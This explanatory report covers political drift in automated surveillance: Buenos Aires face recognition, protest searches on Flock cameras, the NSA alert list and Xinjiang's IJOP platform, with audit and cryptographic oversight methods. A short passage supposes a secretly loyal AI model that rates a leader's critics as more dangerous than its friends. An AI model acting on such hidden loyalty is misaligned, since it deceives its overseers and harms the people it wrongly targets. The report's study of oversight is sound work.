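# Loss of control over automated surveillance and targeting systems that serve their operators' political interests

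## What the risk is and how a security system comes to target opponents

Police forces, intelligence agencies and armies use automated systems to help choose whom to watch, stop, detain or attack. A legislature or a court normally allows such a system for a stated purpose, such as finding fugitives or preventing terrorist attacks. Loss of control means that the system comes to serve another purpose without approval from anyone entitled to make that change. In the political form of this failure, the system singles out protesters, journalists, opposition politicians or other critics of those in power. Governments did the same with paper files and informers. Automation makes this targeting cheaper and larger in scale, and sometimes leaves it unclear whether any person chose the targets.

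A court case in Buenos Aires shows how this can begin. In 2019 the city government began using face-recognition software on some of its street and station cameras. The software compared passers-by with CONARC, Argentina's national list of fugitives, and alerted police when it found a match. City law allowed searches only for people on that list or named in a court order. Campaigners sued, and a judge asked for the records. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, the fugitive list held at most 35,000 entries, yet the city had asked the national identity registry for biometric data 9,392,372 times. The search system contained 15,459 people who were not on the fugitive list, and someone had erased 356 records by hand.

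The registry requests covered human rights activists, journalists and politicians of several parties. *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) recounts that the city requested the data of Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then vice president, 226 times. Marcelo D'Alessandro, then the city's security minister, said that the system had caught almost 1,700 fugitives, including murderers and rapists. He said that the requests were identity checks and that police searched for nobody by face without a court order. The forensic audit contradicts him on the court orders. It does not show that the activists were among the 15,459, and a request for someone's data does not prove that police then used the cameras to search for that person. The unlawful list is documented, but its political use remains an allegation, which the city authorities deny, as Context, a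 Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, reported in 2024. A judge ruled in September 2022 that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. An appeals court upheld her ruling the following April, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the…* (2023) by CELS, a human rights group that took part in the suit.

### Two ways to lose control

A system's operator is the agency that runs it and receives its results, or the leaders of that agency. In Buenos Aires, the operator was the city's security ministry with its police. The authorising body is the legislature, court or public that set the purpose for which the operator may use the system. Drift occurs when the system's targeting moves away from its authorised purpose without a new decision by the authorising body. If the city's legislators had voted to add protest organisers to the list, that would not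 have been drift, though it would have raised grave questions about rights.

The body that authorises a surveillance system can lose control of its operator. The Buenos Aires security law required a public registry of surveillance systems and yearly reports to a special committee. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that almost two years after the launch, the city had created neither the registry nor the committee, and that seventeen accounts with administrator rights could alter or delete data without answering to anyone.

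An operator can also lose control of the system, which then produces results the operator does not want. Guillermo Ibarrola spent six days in custody for an armed robbery in a city 600 kilometres away. The camera had recognised him correctly, but someone had typed his identity number into the record of another man with the same name. City officials acknowledged at least 140 other database errors that led to police checks or arrests. A court with access to tamper-proof logs can restrain an operator who overreaches, but preventing errors like these requires someone to test the data before the cameras go live.

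### What the systems do

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Its developers train it on past examples that people have labeled, such as payments marked as fraud or not fraud, and adjust it until its answers match the labels as often as possible. It gives each new case a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people sought but also flags more people by mistake. The people who label the examples define what the classifier looks for. If old police files label demonstrators as extremists, a classifier trained on those files will tend to do the same.

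A watchlist is the list of people for whom a system searches or raises alerts. The matching software determines only whether a face or number plate belongs to someone on the list. According to the Metropolitan Police in London, cameras cover a specific area, and software compares the people who pass through it with the watchlist. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) explains that police compile the list themselves, generally from custody photographs. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, describes the equivalent for cars, in which a camera reads each plate and software immediately compares it with a "hotlist" of vehicles. Because whoever compiles the list chooses the targets, the software can match every face correctly and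 still serve a political end.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training makes them follow instructions. With only a written instruction, and no watchlist or labelled examples, an agency could have one read a million social-media posts and pick out the hostile ones. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can search a database, read the result, choose the next search and send an alert, over many steps, without a person approving each one. An operator who uses an agent lets it make some of the choices that an analyst used to make.

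### Four routes to political targeting

The simplest way for a security system to come to target opponents is for a government to order it. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) describes how Argentina's national government, under President Javier Milei, adopted an "anti-picket" protocol that lets federal forces identify protesters and collect information on them, their organisations and their vehicles. The government also set up an AI unit for security whose remit includes facial recognition and crime prediction. It made these changes mainly by decree and resolution, without legislative debate. Amnesty International, a campaigning organisation, interprets the measures as designed to control dissent. That interpretation is open to argument, but the powers are set out openly in published rules.

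Repurposing is drift that occurs when people use an existing system for a new end, and a single officer can start it. Flock Safety, a US company, supplies cameras that photograph every passing car and a database that thousands of agencies can search. EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. The search form has a field for the reason, where officers often typed only "protest". Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 such searches. In Tempe, Arizona, officers looking into a "No Kings" protest, one of a series of marches against the Trump administration, appear to have searched for any red vehicle that passed within a certain period.

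The hundreds of protest-related searches are a very small share of the 12 million, and some had good grounds. Police in Wichita, Kansas, for example, ran 22 after a tip that someone meant to harm people at protests. But EFF could count only the searches in which officers named a protest, and about a fifth of all the entries it reviewed gave reasons as vague as "investigation". The records show that officers used the network to look into protests, though they don't show how often or how many of the searches concerned a crime.

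Sometimes a system's original purpose is too loosely defined for anyone to say whether its use has drifted. After a large rally in September 2025, the head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, said that the force had not used live facial recognition at any London protest, as Jaffer reported in *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*. The force first did so in May 2026, at an anti-immigration march. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the police cited intelligence about a possible threat from someone attending, while the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that identity checks must not become a condition of free speech. Britain regulates the technology through a patchwork of recommendations, as Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) point out in *From Democracies to Autocracies*.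 Without a law that fixes the purpose, critics cannot clearly show that the police have exceeded it.

Biased proxies and labels can also make a security system target opponents, even when no one has a political motive. A proxy is a measurable trait used in place of the thing sought, such as phone habits in place of intent to commit violence. Critics of a government may share the trait for innocent reasons, since people who organise marches also use encrypted messages and meet in small groups. Labels do similar damage once they enter a database. In 2005 and 2006, an undercover Maryland state trooper attended more than two dozen meetings and protests of groups opposed to the death penalty and the Iraq war. She found essentially no evidence of planned crime. Her unit still filed activists under headings such as "Terrorism - Anti-War Protestor". It passed some of the entries to a federally funded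 database that, as the ACLU of Maryland notes, existed to help agencies fight the drug trade.

*Review of Maryland State Police Covert Surveillance* (Sachs, 2008), requested by the governor, examined how this had happened. Sachs found no evidence that the police wanted to suppress anyone's views, and concluded that each officer believed they were protecting the public. The police suggested that the software's technical limits had kept them from choosing a more accurate description. Sachs accepted that the software had many faults and encouraged police to include too many people, but he found no justification, technical or otherwise, for creating the terrorism labels. One of the files sent to the federal database listed two nuns as suspects. The Washington Times (2008) reported that by October 2008 the number of people known to carry the label there had grown from one to 53. A classifier trained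 on such files would treat opposition to a war as a sign of terrorism, and if police then watched the people it flagged, their reports would supply more of the same data.

Model loyalty is an AI model's tendency to favour a particular person, company or government. It is a secret loyalty if someone built it in deliberately and hid it from users and inspectors. Such a model could rate a leader's critics as more dangerous than the leader's friends even if nobody ordered this, no officer misused the system and the files contained no mistakes. Courts, official reviews and search logs provide evidence of those other three routes, while the evidence for model loyalty consists mainly of experiments. Model loyalty could produce either kind of loss of control. If the model favours its operator, the authorising body loses control of it, and if it favours its manufacturer or a foreign state, the operator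 loses control as well.

### Rare targets and false flags

Even an honest operator with an accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people if the people sought are rare. Suppose that a country of 10 million contains 1,000 people who are plotting violence, and that the operator runs a detector over everyone. It catches 99% of the plotters, which makes 990. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, which makes 99,990. That 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of people who are not what the system seeks but whom it flags anyway. The operator receives about 101,000 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to a plotter:

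990 / (990 + 99,990) ≈ 0.98%

The false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand before even half of the people named were plotters.

Now suppose that 500,000 of the innocent people are critics of the government, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 1%, perhaps because it relies on a proxy that they share. The number of critics wrongly flagged rises from 5,000 to 25,000, while the other 9,499,000 innocent people still account for 94,990 false flags. Critics are 5% of the population but now receive 21% of the false flags. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%, so a test that reports a single figure would barely show the change. An auditor has to measure the rate among critics separately, which means someone must first identify the critics, and a list of them is itself dangerous.

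Police looking for known fugitives are also trying to find very few people in very large crowds. According to Statewatch, 1.7 million face scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026, or about one arrest for every 39,000 scans. These figures don't include how many people police stopped by mistake, so they don't give an error rate. A watchlist match is easier to check than a prediction, because an officer can compare the name on the warrant with an identity card but has no document that shows whether a stranger intends violence.

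### When human review becomes a formality

The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks a system's result before anyone acts on it. Reviewing the 101,000 names in the example above at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, about a year's work for ten full-time analysts. A hurried reviewer is more likely to face an inquiry for clearing a real plotter than for confirming a false flag.

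Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount information that contradicts them, adds to the pressure of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from AI, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected errors less often when corrections took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Review software would create the same difference in effort if confirming a target took one click but rejecting it required a written explanation.

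It is less certain how far such results apply to trained police or intelligence analysts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the participants who showed the bias were online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing something close to their real work showed much less of it, or none, plausibly because they had a motive to check. Some officers in Buenos Aires apparently lacked that motive. In certain detentions, they never compared the warrant with the detainee's identity document, which would have exposed the mistake.

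One safeguard is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. They then rely on the recommendation less, according to a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) discusses. They also like and trust such designs less, so an agency that lets its staff choose the software will probably end up without this safeguard.

### AI policing and democracy

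Some scholars argue more broadly that AI policing pushes democracies toward authoritarian rule even when nobody intends it. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, gives several reasons. Wages used to limit how many people a state could watch, and cameras with automated analysis remove much of that limit. Constant observation also catches almost everyone in some minor offence, such as speeding or jaywalking. US law allows arrests for such offences, so officials could selectively arrest their opponents. A force that consists largely of machines also needs fewer people, and it can carry out an unlawful order without their agreement. Tokson cites early findings that fewer people protest where public safety agencies have acquired AI surveillance. He proposes that judges oversee camera networks, that police search footage only after someone has reported a crime, and that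 civilian boards decide which offences the systems may police.

One counterargument is that institutions decide the outcome, not tools. States can use the same camera network whether or not their courts, legislators and journalists are able to stop its misuse. Sania and her colleagues partly support this view. They compared six systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam and police software in Xinjiang, and concluded that authoritarian effects come from the choices of developers, administrators and users and are "not inevitable". Amsterdam formally dismantled its detector after a series of bias audits.

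Their other main finding weakens the more comfortable version of the reply. They expected the features that enable repression, such as merged databases and unenforced safeguards, to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. Their method cannot settle the dispute, because they looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it to later work. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, expressly takes no position on whether AI is a central cause of the worldwide turn toward authoritarian politics. It argues only that AI can strengthen executives and weaken basic rights, including in liberal democracies. The evidence supports that narrower claim better than it supports a general push toward authoritarian rule.

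Institutions in Buenos Aires did stop the system, though late. The legally required oversight committee did not exist, and it took a lawsuit and a forensic search of the ministry's computers to uncover the extra names. The system was still out of use when Amnesty International published its findings in August 2026, but by then the city had bought more cameras and drones, and the national government had acquired a licence for Clearview AI, a service that identifies faces in photographs. Amnesty interviewed 21 residents, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and some said they now avoid certain protests for fear of being identified. The sample is small and leans toward people with reason to worry. The appeals court allowed the city to switch the system back on once oversight bodies are working, someone has investigated whether the system affects some groups more than others, and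 the public has been told how it operates.

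## The NSA's telephone alert list, an automated search that exceeded its court orders

Unlike the city of Buenos Aires, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a court, in-house lawyers and an inspector general overseeing its collection of telephone records. Its automated search of those records still broke the court's orders every day for more than two and a half years. The orders and the agency's sworn explanations, which the government later declassified, describe the unauthorised searches but contain no finding that the NSA targeted anyone for political reasons.

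### What the court allowed

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In May 2006 it first allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk from telephone companies. A call record shows which number called which, and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. In the court's *Order* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. The court approved the collection because the government swore that it was vital and accepted strict limits on access to the records.

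The main limit allowed the NSA to search with a number only if facts gave rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist group covered by the order. For an American's number, that suspicion could not rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. An analyst could then list every number the approved number had been in contact with and repeat this for up to three steps, a method called contact chaining. One poorly chosen starting number could therefore bring tens of thousands of people into a search. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, the search would return 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 numbers, or about 65,600.

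The NSA built the alert list before the court's order, to help analysts decide which records to look at first. Every day, software compared incoming records with the list and notified counterterrorism staff of any match. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a declaration by Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, explains that the list was divided into approved and unapproved numbers. A match with an approved number could start contact chaining automatically, while a match with an unapproved number prompted a supervisor to decide whether that number met the standard.

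On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 had met the standard. The court's orders prohibited the NSA from comparing the other 15,900 (89%) with the records.

### How the gap arose and lasted

The court had restricted access to "archived data". Within the NSA, that phrase meant records already stored in the database that analysts searched, not incoming records still being processed. The day after the court's first order, the staff who ran the system sent draft procedures to the agency's lawyers. A lawyer approved them the same day and added a reminder about the suspicion standard for the archive. Nobody seems to have regarded the daily comparison as a search. Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of the phrase "strains credulity", because the agency decided when to archive a record and so could have made the rule optional.

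The court did not learn of the problem because the NSA's reports were false. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first progress report and wrote that every foreign number on the alert list had met the standard. He asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the draft was true, but none of them corrected the passage, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report until December 2008. The reports also gave the wrong length for the list, a mistake that counting its entries would have exposed. Their figures, 3,980 numbers in 2006 and 27,090 in late 2008, came from a separate table that recorded which numbers had passed the suspicion test.

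According to the Department of Justice filing, five people who received the reports to the court knew, or may have known, from May 2006 that the alert list contained unapproved numbers. Alexander cautioned that receiving a report does not mean having read it. In April 2006, the inspector general's office had suggested that the court's order spell out the alert process, but the operational staff did not act on the suggestion. They later told the office that all the numbers were approved, so its auditors concentrated on analysts' searches of the archive. Justice Department staff attended at least eight oversight sessions, but no one raised the matter. Alexander acknowledged that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system's architecture.

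Justice Department lawyers noticed the error at a briefing on 9 January 2009, when they asked about the alert process and realised that the answer might not match the reports. They notified the court six days later. NSA engineers tried to restrict the process to approved numbers but loaded the wrong list, and they shut the process down on 24 January.

The court that authorised the programme had lost control of the NSA, which operated it. The automated comparison had exceeded the court's orders almost from the first day, so this was not gradual drift. The NSA was not fully in control of the system either, since nobody there could describe all of it accurately.

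Alexander said that the unapproved numbers were associated with the same class of terrorism targets as the approved ones, and that none of the 275 reports the NSA had issued from these records began with a search on an unapproved number. Both claims come from the NSA itself, though nothing in Walton's order contradicts them. A blog post, emptywheel's *project minaret*, interprets another passage in Alexander's statements to mean that the NSA put about 3,000 Americans on a watchlist without confirming that they weren't chosen for their speech, religion or politics. If that reading is right, the agency skipped the safeguard that would have caught political targeting, but this would not show that any such targeting occurred.

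### The court's response

Walton found that the NSA had broken the access rules so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". In one violation besides the alert list, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records over five days in April 2008, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The agency retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Even so, two analysts searched with 280 unchecked numbers the following winter. In February 2009 an internal review found a second automated tool that had been running unapproved searches since May 2006.

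On 2 March 2009 Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted that national security depended on it, but he barred the NSA from using the records for intelligence unless the court approved searches case by case. In an emergency that threatened life, the agency could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still open the records to check the data and repair the system.

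He also demanded evidence that the programme was valuable enough to justify its intrusion on privacy. After nearly three years, the government had cited three preliminary FBI investigations that began with tips from the records, and Walton did not find the mere opening of an investigation particularly significant. In a separate matter before the court, the NSA had installed a filter to prevent excess collection at a site that opened in July 2008, but discovered the following January that the filter had never worked there. Walton therefore required sworn statements that the agency had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked.

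The court let the NSA resume approving its own searches in September 2009. But that November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Walton found the agency's reports on its queries not detailed enough to resolve his concern about Americans who were not under investigation. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to request them by specific number. The NSA stopped using this narrower system in 2019, and the legal authority for it expired the following year.

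### Technical checks on searches and lists

An agency can build the suspicion standard into the software. An officer first records the number, the suspected group and the supporting facts. A second person approves the entry and sets an expiry date. The software then lets people and automated processes read the records only if it finds a valid approval. The NSA planned such a check for contact chaining in 2009, with a few staff able to bypass it in urgent cases. Its original design required approval before chaining, but not before the daily comparison. The check has to cover every program that reads the data, and the NSA was still identifying those programs at the time.

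A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes to the record of searches. One common design is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The software computes each new code from the latest entry together with the previous code:

code 2 = H(code 1, entry 2)

code 3 = H(code 2, entry 3)

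Every evening the agency sends the latest code to the court. If an official later deletes entry 2, code 3 no longer fits what comes before it. The official could recalculate the whole chain, but the final code would then differ from the one the court holds. Such a chain would have exposed the manual deletions in Buenos Aires. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes such methods as deterrence, because cryptographic tools can leave traces that link a violation to its cause. But a hash chain protects only the entries the software writes. Even a perfect log of analysts' searches would have omitted the daily comparison, because the NSA did not count it as a search.

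Shared approval prevents one office from opening the data alone. The agency encrypts the records and divides the key among several holders, such as itself, the court and an independent inspector. Suppose the key is the number 7. A program picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no information about the key.

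*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes a related method, a protocol that takes in a large set of encrypted records and decrypts only those of the people a warrant targets. Applied to the alert list, it would have kept every record without a match encrypted. The key-holders would still have needed to inspect the list itself. If they had relied on the NSA's description of the list, as the court did, they would have approved 15,900 numbers that did not qualify.

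### What an independent sample can find

An inspector who cannot read a whole list can check a random part of it. If a share p of the entries is improper and the inspector draws n of them, the probability of finding at least one improper entry is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are improper and an inspector draws 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one improper entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The NSA's list would have needed far fewer checks. Only 10.8% of its numbers were approved, so an inspector who checked two at random would have had a 1 − 0.108², or about 99%, chance of finding at least one that was not.

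However, that inspector would have had to sample the alert list. The NSA's auditors examined searches of the archive, and no sample of those searches, of any size, could have revealed what was on the list.

Sampling also works much less well against the abuse that matters most in politics, the targeting of a few chosen people. If an official added five rivals to an otherwise proper list of 17,835, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 8% of the time. An inspector would need to check roughly 8,000 entries for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking every entry for an approval is a better defence, as long as the official cannot also write the approvals.

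### Proving that secret surveillance follows the rules

Cryptographers have tried to let the public check surveillance without revealing its targets. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) traces part of this work to a design by Kroll and colleagues for carrying out warrant requests privately while still allowing audits. Frankle, Park and colleagues built on that design in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), which proposes a scheme for sealed surveillance orders in the ordinary federal courts.

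In their design, judges, law-enforcement agencies and technology companies each publish a commitment for every step they take, such as issuing an order, sending a request or answering one. A commitment hides its contents but prevents its author from changing them later. The participants then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that their actions are consistent with one another without revealing anything else. Finally, the courts use multi-party computation, which calculates totals without anyone disclosing their own figures, to produce statistics on how much surveillance they have approved. Frankle and his colleagues built a prototype that arranges this calculation in layers matching the hierarchy of the courts. They reported that it ran efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary.

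The scheme is strongest where an outside party sees each request. If an agency demanded data from more accounts than a judge had allowed, it would have to explain why its request did not match the order, and the company's commitment would make the request hard to conceal. In the NSA case, the telephone companies delivered all their records every day, as the court had ordered, and the agency then made the unlawful comparison on its own computers. All the commitments could have matched while the alert list ran, because a cryptographic proof covers only the facts entered in the log, and an operator who controls the log can leave facts out.

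The proposed cryptographic schemes have not yet replaced the reporting that the law requires. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) examined the transparency mechanisms already in use for these letters, which are one kind of government demand for records, and left it to future work and Congress to combine those mechanisms with the cryptographic proposals.

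### US oversight in late 2026

The surveillance court now supervises another large programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies. The programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). It also collects Americans' communications with those targets, and FBI agents can search the database for an American's messages without a warrant.

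Some past FBI searches of a database collected for foreign intelligence came closer to politics than anything documented about the alert list. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) notes that declassified court opinions describe extensive FBI misuse, including searches connected with racial-justice protests and with subjects of the 6 January 2021 Capitol riot inquiry. Like the protest searches on Flock's network, these searches do not in themselves establish a political motive, but they show that agents searched for people connected with political events.

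Compliance has since improved, according to government figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a law-blog post that argues for keeping the programme, summarises a staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and the bureau followed the search rules 98.5% of the time. If that rate held for all 7,400, about 110 searches broke the rules. The percentage does not show whether those searches concerned random people or a particular group.

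The staff report also describes a menu that let agents narrow their results to particular people, some of them Americans. Officials did not originally count this filtering as a separate search, but the Justice Department has since decided that it is one, and agents must now record it. The NSA had made a similar mistake with "archived data", when it defined an automated step in a way that exempted it from the rules.

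Congress has not settled whether agents should need a warrant. A House amendment to require one failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024. In April 2026 lawmakers passed two short extensions of Section 702, and the House approved a milder package that the Senate did not take up. The package would have required a lawyer's approval before targeted reviews of Americans' information and a written reason for every search, and it would have punished intentional misuse with up to five years in prison. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, argued against requiring a warrant for information the government has already collected lawfully. Supporters of the warrant reply that the Fourth Amendment protects Americans' messages however the government obtained them. Neither the warrant requirement nor the House package would cover data agencies buy from commercial brokers, or the records immigration officers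 make about people who observe raids.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until that certification expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). In November the government asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress sits. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, expects any renewal after that to be very different. By 18 November, congressional leaders had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

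The Oversight Board's independence is also in dispute. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed two of its members without cause. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer argued before a federal appeals court in November that Congress moved the board out of the president's executive office to protect it from him. If the president may dismiss members at will, he can remove the people who check the searches of the intelligence agencies he heads.

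## Predicting disloyalty in China, from the Xinjiang police platform to Geedge

Police in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west, answer only to the Communist Party, whereas the court that supervised the NSA could demand explanations and restrict the agency's searches. The Xinjiang police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines records about residents and sends officers to investigate the people it flags. Xinjiang is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible put the number of people held in political education camps at up to one million. There is strong evidence that the platform contributed to mass detention. Leaked official papers record that in one week of June 2017, local authorities detained most of the people it flagged. More recently, Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship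 equipment, has tried to develop AI that predicts who may become a political risk, but this work appears to be at the research stage.

### What the platform collects and flags

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officers use to communicate with it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) says the researchers could not log in or connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what the app asked officers to record and investigate, but not how the central system made its selections.

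Cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries supply some of the data automatically, as do devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have gates called "data doors", which read those codes from the phones of people who think they are only showing an identity card. Officials collect the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit and watch residents, often at home. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation, and for whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types" of special interest. It links all of this to the person's national identity number.

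The platform flagged people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else, left their home district without police permission or stayed abroad "for too long". Officers also had to record whether someone used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people get around censorship. Other warning signs were avoiding the front door, seldom talking to neighbours and donating to mosques. Officers could also investigate someone because a relative had got a new phone number. Most of these criteria did not mention religion or ethnicity.

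If a household's electricity use rose sharply, the central system sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone, with the meter reading and the dates. The officer had to find out why and choose the reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation work and farming. Another option, "no explanation", marked the person as suspicious. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate in depth, gave a reason and sent the form back. Other missions required the officer to search a phone or list a person's bank accounts and relatives.

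Much of the platform appears to run on simple rules of the form "if a, then b". For example, if the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner, an officer must investigate. The platform can detect this because drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card to buy fuel since July 2016. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also used more advanced algorithms. Some of the cameras recognise faces, but the rules that flagged people as suspicious may not have needed machine learning.

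At checkpoints, the platform could prompt officers to collect information from a person on its watchlist, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in detention for "disturbing social order". He moved about freely for a week after his release, then set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre. Police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places.

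### One week in June 2017

The China Cables are leaked Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published in November 2019. They include confidential bulletins about the platform from the regional Party command that ran the security campaign. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local authorities, who recorded these outcomes:

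| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the same figures. Two-thirds of the people flagged were detained within the week. Officials apparently meant to detain the 5,508 as well, which would have brought the share to nearly nine in ten. The four outcomes add up to 23,993 people. None of the four covers people whom officers checked and cleared, though some of the remaining 419 may have been cleared. In the English translation, the prefectures' totals add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the overall total, so at least one figure is wrong, but the difference is too small to change the general result.

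Officers had trouble finding many of the people they were sent to check. Some had moved away, some phones were in other people's names, and some identity documents belonged to people who had died. Xinjiang's leaders treated these problems as further grounds for suspicion. The command described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down. Zhu Hailun, then the region's security chief, added a handwritten note telling local Party leaders and police chiefs to intensify the checks and report the results.

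The Chinese government disputes all this and called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" when The Guardian asked about them. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) records that its embassy in London denied there were "detention camps" in Xinjiang and described the facilities as vocational education and training centres. ICIJ had linguists and other experts examine the papers. One of them, James Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched official templates completely. Even if the bulletins are genuine, they show only what officials reported to their superiors, and officials under pressure may have exaggerated.

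Beijing presents its campaign in Xinjiang as a fight against separatism, terrorism and extremism. It points to attacks such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In a 2019 white paper, it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. Human Rights Watch acknowledges reports of several violent incidents, but notes that the government controls information so tightly that outsiders can hardly check how many there were or who was behind them.

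### From terrorism to untrustworthiness

In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract for a system that would predict terrorism by collecting information about citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging anything unusual. One of the platform's proxies for terrorism was repeatedly opening and closing an account. The Party committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports at least 4,122 people who had done this three or more times with the same identity card since September 2015. People might do this to hide from the police or to find a cheaper phone contract.

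The screening of people who used a file-sharing app called Kuai Ya went far beyond its stated purpose of finding those who used it to spread violent terrorist videos. According to the committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users and produced a list of 40,557 with several "harmful tags". The bulletin's breakdown of the people involved includes 32 who had joined terrorist organisations and 5,576 who were merely associated with unauthorised imams. Officers had three days to check everyone on the list. If they could not rule out suspicion, they were to put the person in "concentrated training" for further screening, so they could detain people without evidence against them.

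Chinese law made this easier by defining extremism so broadly that the authorities could punish people for wearing "abnormal" beards or giving babies names that "exaggerate religious fervor". Officials also worked under the slogan that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Human Rights Watch concluded that fighting genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform. That is a judgement about motive, and some of the app's instructions did concern violence, such as those to look for violent videos and the families of suicide bombers. The bulletins do establish that officials could detain people without any evidence that they had planned or supported an attack.

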